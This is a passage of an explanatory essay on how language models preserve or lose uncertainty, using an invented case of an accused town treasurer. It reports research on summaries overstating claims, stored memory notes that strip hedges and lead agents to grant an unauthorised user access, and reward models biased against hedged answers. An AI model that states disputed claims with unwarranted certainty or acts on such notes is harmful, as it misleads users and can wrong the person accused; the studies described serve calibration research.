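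A summary can also make a claim too broad while keeping its hedge. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity or a reference to the people studied, moving a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. In the treasurer case, "eleven payments had no invoices" might become "the town's payments lack invoices".

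Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion of this kind. Among summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, the share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals on this measure. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates when it rewrote science as news, so a model family that avoids broadening claims may still change how certain they sound.

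Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with the summaries experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so they were probably more careful than the general press.

Two prompts tested as remedies gave mixed results. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to preserve the source's level of certainty may work better than asking for accuracy in general because it identifies what to keep, but the studies of the two prompts used different models and measured different things.

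The other remedy is to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, but a developer can't assume that this will preserve hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. But when Belem and colleagues made models always choose the most probable next word, which has the same effect as the lowest temperature, certainty distortion increased in every model.

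### AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers more kinds of error. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. They evaluated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Of all the answers, 31% had significant problems with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context. In 6%, the assistant seriously failed to separate opinion from fact.

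None of these figures measures lost hedges, so it would be wrong to cite the 45% as the rate at which answers overstate certainty. The 6% comes closest to measuring this. In one such answer, Copilot drew on an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra and presented his praise of NATO as fact. The sourcing problems include answers that name no source or credit the wrong one, which leaves the reader in the same position as the second rewrite about the treasurer does.

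An assistant can also misreport a source's silence as a denial. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity noted that a Georgian broadcaster's website had no information about it and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The journalists were judging how assistants treated work from the journalists' own employers, broadcasters that want AI companies to treat it differently. The assistants tested are also more than a year old. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, so the 2025 rates may not apply to current products. The standard behind the ratings is more durable. Under the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), assistants should convey how much certainty a statement warrants and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

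### Why stored notes are riskier

A user who doubts a summary can usually open the original, but a model that relies on notes from an earlier conversation often can't, because the system kept the note and discarded the conversation. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example where someone tells an AI agent, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system records that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. A later step reads the note and gives her access she isn't entitled to.

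In a sample of memory notes, Kwon found that lost doubt or attribution accounted for 55% of the faulty notes from conversations containing hearsay, but only 7% of the faulty notes from business email.

A program can compare each note with its source, but only if it can recognise expressions of doubt. Kwon's word lists found 94% of negations such as "not" in documents they had not been tuned on, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because English has so many ways to express doubt. Adding forty phrases raised the detection rate from 25% to 92% on the examples used to choose them, but the rate on new examples was only 14%. A language model asked about each sentence did better than a word list, but still missed about a fifth of the hedges and two fifths of the attributions.

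In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what models do with such notes. Five models decided whether to grant requests from Alice, who had permission only to view files. Each had a note containing the false claim that she was an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, all five wrongly granted 81% of her requests. Adding "a user states" made little difference to four of them. With "probably", the rate fell to zero in two models and to between 24% and 40% in the others. "Reportedly" had about the same effect as a flat statement on most models, so the second rewrite about the treasurer might influence a model almost as much as the third.

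Notes also go out of date. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost that status, and news of the change never reached the memory system. Two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, kept her promotion as a plain fact. A Claude model that relied on their notes wrongly granted 69% of 16 requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the note and the model granted none of the requests.

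### Which expressions of doubt survive compression

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, examined how to write a note so that its doubt survives when a model condenses it. The experiment used sixty invented claims on seven kinds of subject. Kwon wrote each claim in two ways, with the same source and the same degree of doubt. Applied to the treasurer, the two forms would be:

- "The treasurer took the money (per a former colleague; unconfirmed)."
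- "The treasurer took the money. SOURCE: a former colleague. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed."

A model then condensed each note and seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another run of the same model, which saw only the summary, judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with some qualification, or was missing. Each claim went through this three times at each word limit, giving 360 trials per form and model.

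| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt survived in labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt survived in brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims for which labelled fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |

At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, but only 11% of the labelled ones. It left out about half the claims in each form. Leaving out an accusation is much less harmful than storing it as a fact.

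The labelled notes were slightly longer, so Kwon tested whether length explained the difference. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed note made it the longest version but did not help either model. The extra words gave the model more text to cut without making the doubt any plainer. Adding labels to unlabelled source and certainty lines raised survival by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet.

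Explicit notes written as full sentences, such as "This came from a former colleague. It is unconfirmed", worked about as well as labelled fields, with no detectable difference on either model. Compared with a shorter note without brackets, full sentences raised survival by 12.5 points on Haiku but by almost nothing on Sonnet, so Kwon does not claim to know why explicit notes survive better.

Kwon published a prediction in advance, tested Haiku on sixty new claims, and confirmed the main result, with labelled fields having an advantage of 15.6 points. But the material is synthetic, one person wrote all of it, and both models come from the same company. An earlier test with only ten claims had found no reliable difference. The word limits were extreme, at most about three words per note, and the advantage was small when the limits were looser.

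### Storing claim, source, status and date separately

These results support giving a claim's status its own place in a note instead of leaving it in an adjective or a bracket. Kwon proposes four fields, for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date on which it held. With invented dates, notes on the treasurer case might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
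| The treasurer took the money | Former colleague | Allegation; he has not said how he knows | 3 March |
| The treasurer took the money | Local news site | Repeats the colleague's allegation | 5 March |
| The treasurer stole the money | Investigator hired by the town | "Highly likely", from bank records | 20 April |
| Eleven payments had no invoices | Audit | Finding; does not identify who ordered them | 15 June |

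The status column quotes the investigator's words, "highly likely", because a label such as "high certainty" would leave a later reader guessing what he wrote. The second row shows that the news site is not an independent source. The dates show that the accusation is older than the audit and let a model check whether anything has changed since.

Each source has its own row because it is hard to represent disagreement in a single record. Of the six claims on which labelled fields did worst in Kwon's experiment, three had conflicting sources that had to share one field. Separate records would avoid that, but Kwon did not test them.

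A simple program can check such a record without recognising every possible hedge. It can reject a note that leaves the source blank when the original names a speaker, or omits the date when the original gives one. To reject a wrong "asserted" label, it still needs some way to detect whether the original was hedged.

There is little evidence for the full format. The controlled experiment included source and certainty but no date. All four fields appeared only in a pilot with ten notes, where the number of notes that preserved the claim's status rose from three to seven.

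A later model may also not use a claim's status even when the status is kept. In the tests with Alice, Kwon labelled the false note as recorded earlier and not reconciled. This cut wrong decisions from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or a large Qwen model. An instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong decisions, but only because the models then passed every request to someone else, even when the note was correct.

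Access to a second source worked much better. All three models Kwon tested made the right decision every time when they could also see a staff directory with Alice's real status. The directory was always accurate, whereas real sources sometimes contain errors. Still, a system that stores "theft highly likely" should also store a link to the investigator's letter and look for newer documents before it answers, because labelling the note doesn't supply the audit's findings.

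## How to test calibration when the truth is still disputed

Given a claim's source and status, a model still has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Those estimates need to be tested, usually by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model calls 100 claims 90% likely and 70 of them prove true. Its calibration error on these claims is the difference between 90% and 70%, or 20 percentage points. If a model uses many different probabilities, researchers usually group claims with similar probabilities, calculate the error for each group and average the errors, giving larger groups more weight.

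The Brier score compares each probability with its own outcome. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. In the example, each true claim contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The model would have scored the same by answering 50% every time, and would have scored 0.21 by answering 70% every time.

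The 0.04 difference between 0.25 and 0.21 is the square of the 20-point gap. To get below 0.21, the model would have to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Calibration does not require this, because a model that answered 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these claims. But such a model could not help anyone decide which claims to believe.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on allegations. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of 900 textbook facts and 100 allegations. If 846 of the facts and 54 of the allegations are true, then 900 of the 1,000 claims are true and the overall calibration error is zero. On the allegations alone, the error is 36 points and the Brier score is 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by answering 50% every time.

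*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar problem in a panel of three older models that judged claims by majority vote. The panel's calibration error was only about 7 points, but no confidence threshold Xu tried separated its correct verdicts from those that picked one side of conflicting evidence. For example, the panel rejected with 96% confidence the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

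Testers should therefore measure calibration on allegations separately. To do that, they need to know which allegations are true, but contested facts have no agreed answer. If a model puts the probability of the treasurer's guilt at 47%, testers have no outcome to compare with that figure. Even a later confession would not show that 47% was a poor estimate on the earlier evidence, because about 47 of every 100 claims with that probability should prove true. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for known outcomes.

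### Disputes that somebody has since resolved

A tester can take an old dispute, give the model the documents that existed before anyone settled it, and score the model's probability against the eventual result. This measures calibration directly, but only on the kinds of dispute that get settled.

Claims with clear verdicts can be a heavily skewed sample. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) started with 302,288 claims that fact-checking organisations had assessed. It removed duplicates and kept only claims rated clearly true or false, excluding ratings such as "partially true". Of the 137,393 remaining claims, 91% were false, so a model could be well calibrated on them by giving every claim a 9% probability of being true, without reading any evidence. The final test set of 5,000 claims was more balanced, with 41% true, but neither figure is a guide to how often colleagues who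 accuse treasurers are right.

Their scoring also ignored degrees of belief. Annotators put answers containing words such as "probably" in an "Other" category, along with answers that gave no verdict. A model that called a false claim "probably false" therefore got the same mark as one that declined to answer.

The model may also have learned the result in training. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have assessed. The model gave the right verdict on 81% from the claim alone, 87% with the annotators' evidence, and 38% with passages from an automatic search. The study treats this as proof that poor retrieval is the bottleneck. But the 81% also suggests that the model already knew many of the answers or could guess them from the wording, in which case its score would show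 little about how it weighs evidence.

Testers can keep outcomes out of the model's training data by using only disputes that ended after its training cutoff. That leaves fewer cases, and disputes that end quickly may be easier than the rest.

### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future also prevent leaks, because the answer does not exist yet. Forecasting sites also define in advance what will count as "yes". But forecasting differs from judging past events, where someone may know the truth and hide it.

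Rewording a question about a past event as a forecast changes what is being asked. Suppose the treasurer is 47% likely to be guilty, and a court would have a 50% chance of convicting her if she were guilty and a 2% chance if she were innocent. The chance of a conviction is then 0.47 × 50% + 0.53 × 2%, or about 25%. A model could get this forecast right by combining a poor estimate of her guilt with a poor estimate of how courts behave.

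Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used forecasting questions to test how models react to news in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. Each model gave one probability as of the question's date and another after reading the news.

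The researchers compared the change with that in the Metaculus forecast instead of the final outcome. They argue that scoring against the outcome would penalise reasonable uncertainty, since a 10% forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. This makes sense for a single revision, but over many questions, scoring against outcomes can reveal errors shared by the whole crowd, which a comparison with the crowd would miss.

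The study covered six open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The best of them matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Adding all the earlier news to the latest item made the two larger models they tested this way less accurate. On average, all six models were further from the crowd after the news than before it.

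Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved too little, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models often moved in the wrong direction. Jhang points out that the study does not directly compare the size of the models' changes with the crowd's. Its main measure, the average squared difference between the two, rises whether a model moves too little or too much. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides small changes. The researchers rescaled the crowd's forecasts with a formula that turns 100% into 0.73, so a model that agreed exactly with the crowd could appear to differ from it.

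### Labels for whether the evidence is enough

Testers can ask an AI system whether the supplied evidence settles a claim, even if they don't know whether the claim is true. FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, labels a claim "not enough information" if the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and uses two labels for unsettled claims, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", alongside "supported" and "refuted". If the only evidence is the audit of the missing invoices, "The treasurer took the money" should get "not enough evidence", whether or not she took it.

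A judge also needs a rule for documents that do not mention the claim. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) allow the label "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. The rule works well for labels but not for probabilities, because a thorough search that finds nothing makes guilt less likely.

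Recent models often recognise insufficient evidence, but they are much worse at recognising conflicting evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. The table shows how many verdicts were correct.

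| Model | Supported (105 claims) | Refuted (105) | Not enough information (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |

Nemotron did best on claims without enough information because it rarely classed any claim as settled. It was right on only 99 claims in total, fewer than the 105 it would have got by answering "refuted" every time. A high score on unsettled claims therefore means little unless the model also identifies settled ones.

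Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The systems they tested this way still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims, although some of those verdicts may have come from memory.

Systems do even worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no entrant in AVeriTeC's second public competition scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" class or the "conflicting" class.

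Xu tested conflicting evidence in more detail, using 150 AVeriTeC claims and the annotators' evidence. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. Even when the prompt described the "conflicting" label at length and gave three examples of it, the models chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims. When the prompt only named the four labels, they did so for 59% to 64%. Prompt wording may also explain some of the very low scores in the table.

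When Xu asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was seriously two-sided, he got a yes from two of the models for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had earlier taken a side. A system could put this question to a model before requesting a verdict, but a related remedy in Xu's study, breaking the claim into parts first, fixed only about half of the errors. The labels are also uncertain, because no published check shows how well annotators agree on which claims are "conflicting".

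Even perfect labels would not measure calibration. "Not enough evidence" is the right label both after the colleague's allegation, when the probability of the treasurer's guilt is 47%, and after a thorough audit has found nothing against her, when the probability is back to 10%. A model could give the right label both times without changing its estimate. A model that ignores weak evidence, as SEC staff did with the warnings about Madoff, would therefore pass a test based only on these labels.

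### Judging models that mark down hedges

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and many of these judges penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Five models then marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer.

GPT-4o marked GPT-4's correct answers as correct 93% of the time when they contained no hedge and 74% of the time when they did. A small Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4 Turbo's did not fall. People were almost unaffected, scoring 87% either way. In a separate test, a larger Llama 3 model preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 59% of the time, but 23% of the time when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

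Those judges are now old, but newer systems have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. All five also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one.

In training, the language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The invented scores below show how a bias against hedges would reward overconfidence:

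| Answer | Biased score | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and flat | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right and hedged | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and flat | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the language model has a 30% chance of being right. With the biased scores, a flat answer averages 0.44 and a hedged one 0.24. The flat answer also scores higher at every other probability, so the model would learn to stop hedging. With the better scores, the flat answer averages 0.30 and the hedged one 0.38, and the flat answer scores higher only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

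Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that corresponds to hedging. The models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they had got wrong, and direct answers on questions they had got right. But the researchers' ideal still ranks an unhedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one. That suits trivia questions with known answers, but when the evidence makes the treasurer's guilt only 47% likely, "She took it" is a bad answer even if she did.

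A tester can avoid the judge's bias by scoring the model's stated probability. For answers in words, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of hedging phrases that people have rated for confidence, and a program that converts hedges into numbers.

Testers should score both the probability a model gives and the wording of its answer, because a model's hedges are a weak guide to its errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. A model might give a sensible probability when asked for one and still write a sentence that sounds certain.

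### A test that varies only the status of the claim

A better test would keep the accusation the same and change only its evidential status. Jhang's comparison of "you learned" with "someone said" comes closest, but it has no standard for how much the models' responses should change.

Invented cases could provide the missing standard. The prompt would say that 10% of similar treasurers were guilty, and how often each kind of evidence appeared against guilty and innocent ones. The tester would then change only the sentence that says where the accusation comes from, and Bayes' rule would give the correct answer each time:

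| What the model reads about the treasurer | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 1 | 10% |
| A rumour with no known source | 1.5 | 14% |
| A former colleague's allegation | 8 | 47% |
| The allegation and a news site's copy of it | 8 | 47% |
| Independent allegations from two colleagues | 64 | 88% |
| A conviction | 200 | 96% |

Each version would go to the model several times in separate conversations, because answers to the same prompt vary. Half of the prompts would ask for the probability that she is innocent, to check whether the model discounts hearsay more on one side. Some prompts would state the accusation more confidently without adding evidence.

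These cases would show whether a model can use reliability figures it has been given, but not whether its own assumptions about real accusers are sensible. To test those assumptions, testers would also need real disputes that were resolved after the model's training, and would give the model only documents that were available before the resolution. They would score allegations, investigators' conclusions and official findings separately. The test would still leave out disputes that nobody ever resolves.

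On the invented cases, the model's average answers should be within 5 points of the correct probabilities. The news site's copy and the more confident wording should change the answers no more than repeating the same prompt does. On the real disputes, the calibration error should be below 5 points for each kind of source. The model's Brier score should also be better than that of a rule that gives every allegation the same probability, equal to the share that proved true. Without this condition, a model could pass by learning the average and ignoring the details of each case.

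The 5-point limits are a matter of judgement, but they determine how many disputes the test needs. If half of all allegations are true, chance alone can move the observed share by 10 points in a sample of 100. It takes about 400 resolved allegations to reduce that to 5 points. A model that passes on the invented cases but fails on the real ones probably weighs accusations correctly but misjudges how often accusers are right. Better information about accusers could help that model, but would do little for one that fails on the invented cases, where the prompt already supplies the figures.

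## How an answer should report what weak evidence supports

After a model estimates the probability that the treasurer is guilty, it has to put its conclusion into words. Chatbot companies and editors who deal with accusations every day have written rules about how to do this.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its goals, which it acknowledges can conflict, include preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The treasurer is one of the "others". The goal of protecting OpenAI gives the company the same motive to hedge as the news site's nervous lawyer, however strong the evidence is.

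Some of the Model Spec's rules are easier to override than others. A blog post about the February 2025 version, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule but "express uncertainty" as only a guideline. OpenAI explained in its April 2025 text that a user has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, asking for the voice of a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

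When a user says "Just give me a straight answer," a model should not drop its hedges and say "Yes, she stole it," because that claims more than anyone has shown. The rules against lying and factual errors are user-level, so this request does not override them. The model can still answer directly by saying "Nobody has established that."

The February 2025 version also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking, like the similar ideal for reward models, suits trivia questions better than disputes.

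According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the same version forbids models to steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Maginative's examples are climate policy and taxation, where people disagree partly about values. On a question of fact, the model still has to decide which perspectives are key and how much space each deserves. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec's preamble should help resolve uncertainty about how to apply the document, which leaves a good deal to the model's judgement.

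Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It allows Claude to depart from an official body's position if the evidence supports doing so, and it treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a form of cowardice. Claude should by default be reticent about its opinions on divisive political questions, but the constitution says this does not justify false balance where the evidence is clear. The constitution generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, and it leaves Claude to judge when evidence is clear enough.

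Under either document, a model should not call the treasurer a thief on the evidence so far. Anthropic's text is more explicit that refusing to say anything useful is also a fault.

### How editors handle accusations

Wikipedia's policy on living persons is stricter than either company's rules. Editors must remove a contentious claim about a living person if it has no good source. If the person is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime, unless a court has convicted them. An article about a public figure can report an allegation that reliable sources have documented well, and should include the person's denial. The treasurer of a small town would probably count as a private person, so Wikipedia might not mention the accusation.

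That caution makes sense for an encyclopedia, which puts an accusation in front of readers who never asked about it, but less so for a chatbot when a town councillor has pasted in the investigator's letter and wants help with it. Wikipedia also bars its editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. A chatbot that followed this rule could not weigh the letter against the audit.

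Under the Associated Press stylebook, reporters should say who is making an allegation, and should not use "alleged" for an event that certainly happened when the dispute is only about who took part. Putting the word in front of everything hides which parts of a story are established. "The alleged disappearance of $40,000" would be wrong, because the audit established that the money left the accounts. The dispute is about whether the treasurer took it, so the answer should say "the colleague alleges that she took it".

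Both sets of rules help a writer avoid spreading unfounded accusations, but neither tells the reader how likely the accusation is to be true.

### Reporting the claims or giving a verdict

A model can report only who claims what. The user can then check each claim against its source, and the model does not have to vouch for any of them. Attributed statements also remain true when new evidence appears. For example, "In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely" will be true whatever anyone later learns about COVID-19.

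But a list of accurate attributions can still mislead. "Britain says that Russia was responsible for the Salisbury poisoning, and Russia denies it" is true, but it creates false balance by giving the two statements equal weight and omitting the public inquiry that tested the evidence. Attribution can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If a model reports that the colleague, the news site and two other websites all say the treasurer took the money, the user may count four witnesses when there is only one.

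The alternative is to give an overall verdict, such as "She probably did it". This answers the user's question, and a model that has read all the documents may weigh them better than a user who has read none. But from the verdict alone, the user cannot tell whether "probably" is based on bank records or gossip, and cannot correct the model if it has counted the news site as a second witness. One model may also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people.

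An answer should attribute each claim and then give a judgement that is clearly the model's own. A model can't avoid judgement by only listing claims, since it has to choose which ones to include and in what order. There is some force to the objection that models often misjudge sources and count repeated claims twice, so they should leave the judgement to the user. But the user can at least see a stated judgement, and can reject it if the grounds appear beside it.

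Sometimes a model should still withhold its estimate. If the only evidence is an anonymous rumour about a private person, any estimate mostly reflects the model's assumptions about people in her position. If the user wants an article for publication, the model should attribute the claims and leave out its own odds, which readers could mistake for a finding.

### What too much hedging costs

An answer that hedges everything can lead to bad decisions, even if it looks safe. The colleague's allegation alone was enough to justify checking the town's accounts, but a councillor who hears only that "the situation is complex" has no reason to order the check. Hedging everything equally also makes the audit's finding sound as doubtful as the allegation.

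Readers respond to hedges. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked about 400 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system said "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they relied less on its mistakes. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedging a doubtful claim is therefore useful, but hedging a well-supported one would presumably make readers trust it less too, so it matters which claims an answer hedges.

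*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged accuracy better when the researchers adjusted the explanations' wording to reflect the model's confidence.

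Models also write hedges that give the reader no information. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models. It distinguished "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, from "performed" hesitancy, such as stock remarks about how complex a subject is. The table gives the average number of each per 100 sentences, and the share of essays that ended by leaving the question open.

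| Writers | Genuine markers | Performed hesitancy | Open endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 2.7% |
| Other people | 18.2 | 5.8 | 8.0% |
| Language models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 24.0% |

The models used genuine markers about as often as people did, but they used twice as much performed hesitancy. They also used more rhetorical devices, including nearly twice as many three-part lists as the experts. Bakhshi combined these counts into a score for how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its grounding:

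score = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed markers per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The models averaged 0.017, the experts 0.009 and the other writers 0.012. The score depends on wording alone, so a "may" counts as genuine even if the writer has no evidence for the claim. A language model could do the labelling, and Bakhshi did not fully check the labels against human readers. The models' instructions also included "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced their performed hesitancy, but the instruction could equally have encouraged it.

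A hedge is empty if it doesn't identify what is missing. "This is a complex matter" is empty because it could introduce any answer. An answer should instead state the specific gap, such as "The audit does not identify who ordered the payments", so that the user knows where to look next.

### Whether a model's hedges match its confidence

To convey its confidence, a model needs words that vary with that confidence. Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times. If nine out of ten answers are consistent with a claim, the model's confidence in it is about 90%.

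Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, compared this figure, C, with how certain the wording sounds, D:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

One score measures how well a model's wording matches its confidence, judged by how consistent its answers are. If a model names a film's director with complete certainty, but only 40% of its answers are consistent with that name, it scores 0.4. Averaged across levels of confidence, a perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5. Three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a difficult set of factual questions. Asking them to express their uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

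Those scores are based on the assumption that a model uses hedges as people do. But a model might use "perhaps" consistently in its own way, and an experienced user could then learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea with 13 models and 11 question sets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

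The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, when the average came from the same collection, and by 12 to 29 points when it came from a different one. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. A user who had learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers on one subject could be badly misled by it on another.

Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one collection to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for one small Qwen model. Larger models were steadier across subjects but no better at using different hedges for different levels of confidence.

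A hedge therefore reasonably suggests that a model is less confident than usual, but whether it uses "likely" or "possibly" reveals little about how confident it is. In these experiments, the models answered questions with fairly short answers and were instructed to use at most one hedge per sentence, so the results could differ for longer answers.

### Two ways to improve the match

Eikema and colleagues improved the match between models' hedges and their confidence by training models on their own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measured how consistent each answer was with the other nine, and chose a hedge to match, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. Another model rewrote the answer to include the hedge, and they then trained the original model on the results. The method does not need the right answers, because it only teaches a model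 to report its existing confidence.

After this training, the three models scored 0.71 to 0.79. The largest model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. Adding the hedge in a separate sentence at the end worked less well.

Some of the resulting answers would be dangerous in a dispute. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. In more than half of its answers to the main test questions, the model described its own guess as "impossible" or "almost impossible". It gave these answers because it lacked the information, but a reader would take them as strong claims that the guess was false. For example, the answer "It is almost impossible that the treasurer took the money" would clear her, when the model should have answered that it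 had too little information.

Agreement between answers also differs from the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence makes the treasurer 53% likely to be innocent, and a model always picks the likelier side. It will answer all ten times that she did not take the money, so this method would teach it to call her innocence "certain". A model that treats an allegation as proof could answer just as consistently that she took it. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

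Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, addressed this problem by using questions with known answers. Their system first estimates how confident an answer is. It can do this from the wording, from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from agreement among 20 sampled answers. It then corrects that estimate p with a formula:

log-odds of corrected estimate = w × log-odds of p + b

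The system learns w and b from the known answers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.4, for example, the confidence of an answer that sounded 90% certain would drop to 67%. The system then searches a list of hedging expressions for those that readers would take to mean about 67%, and another model rewrites the answer using them.

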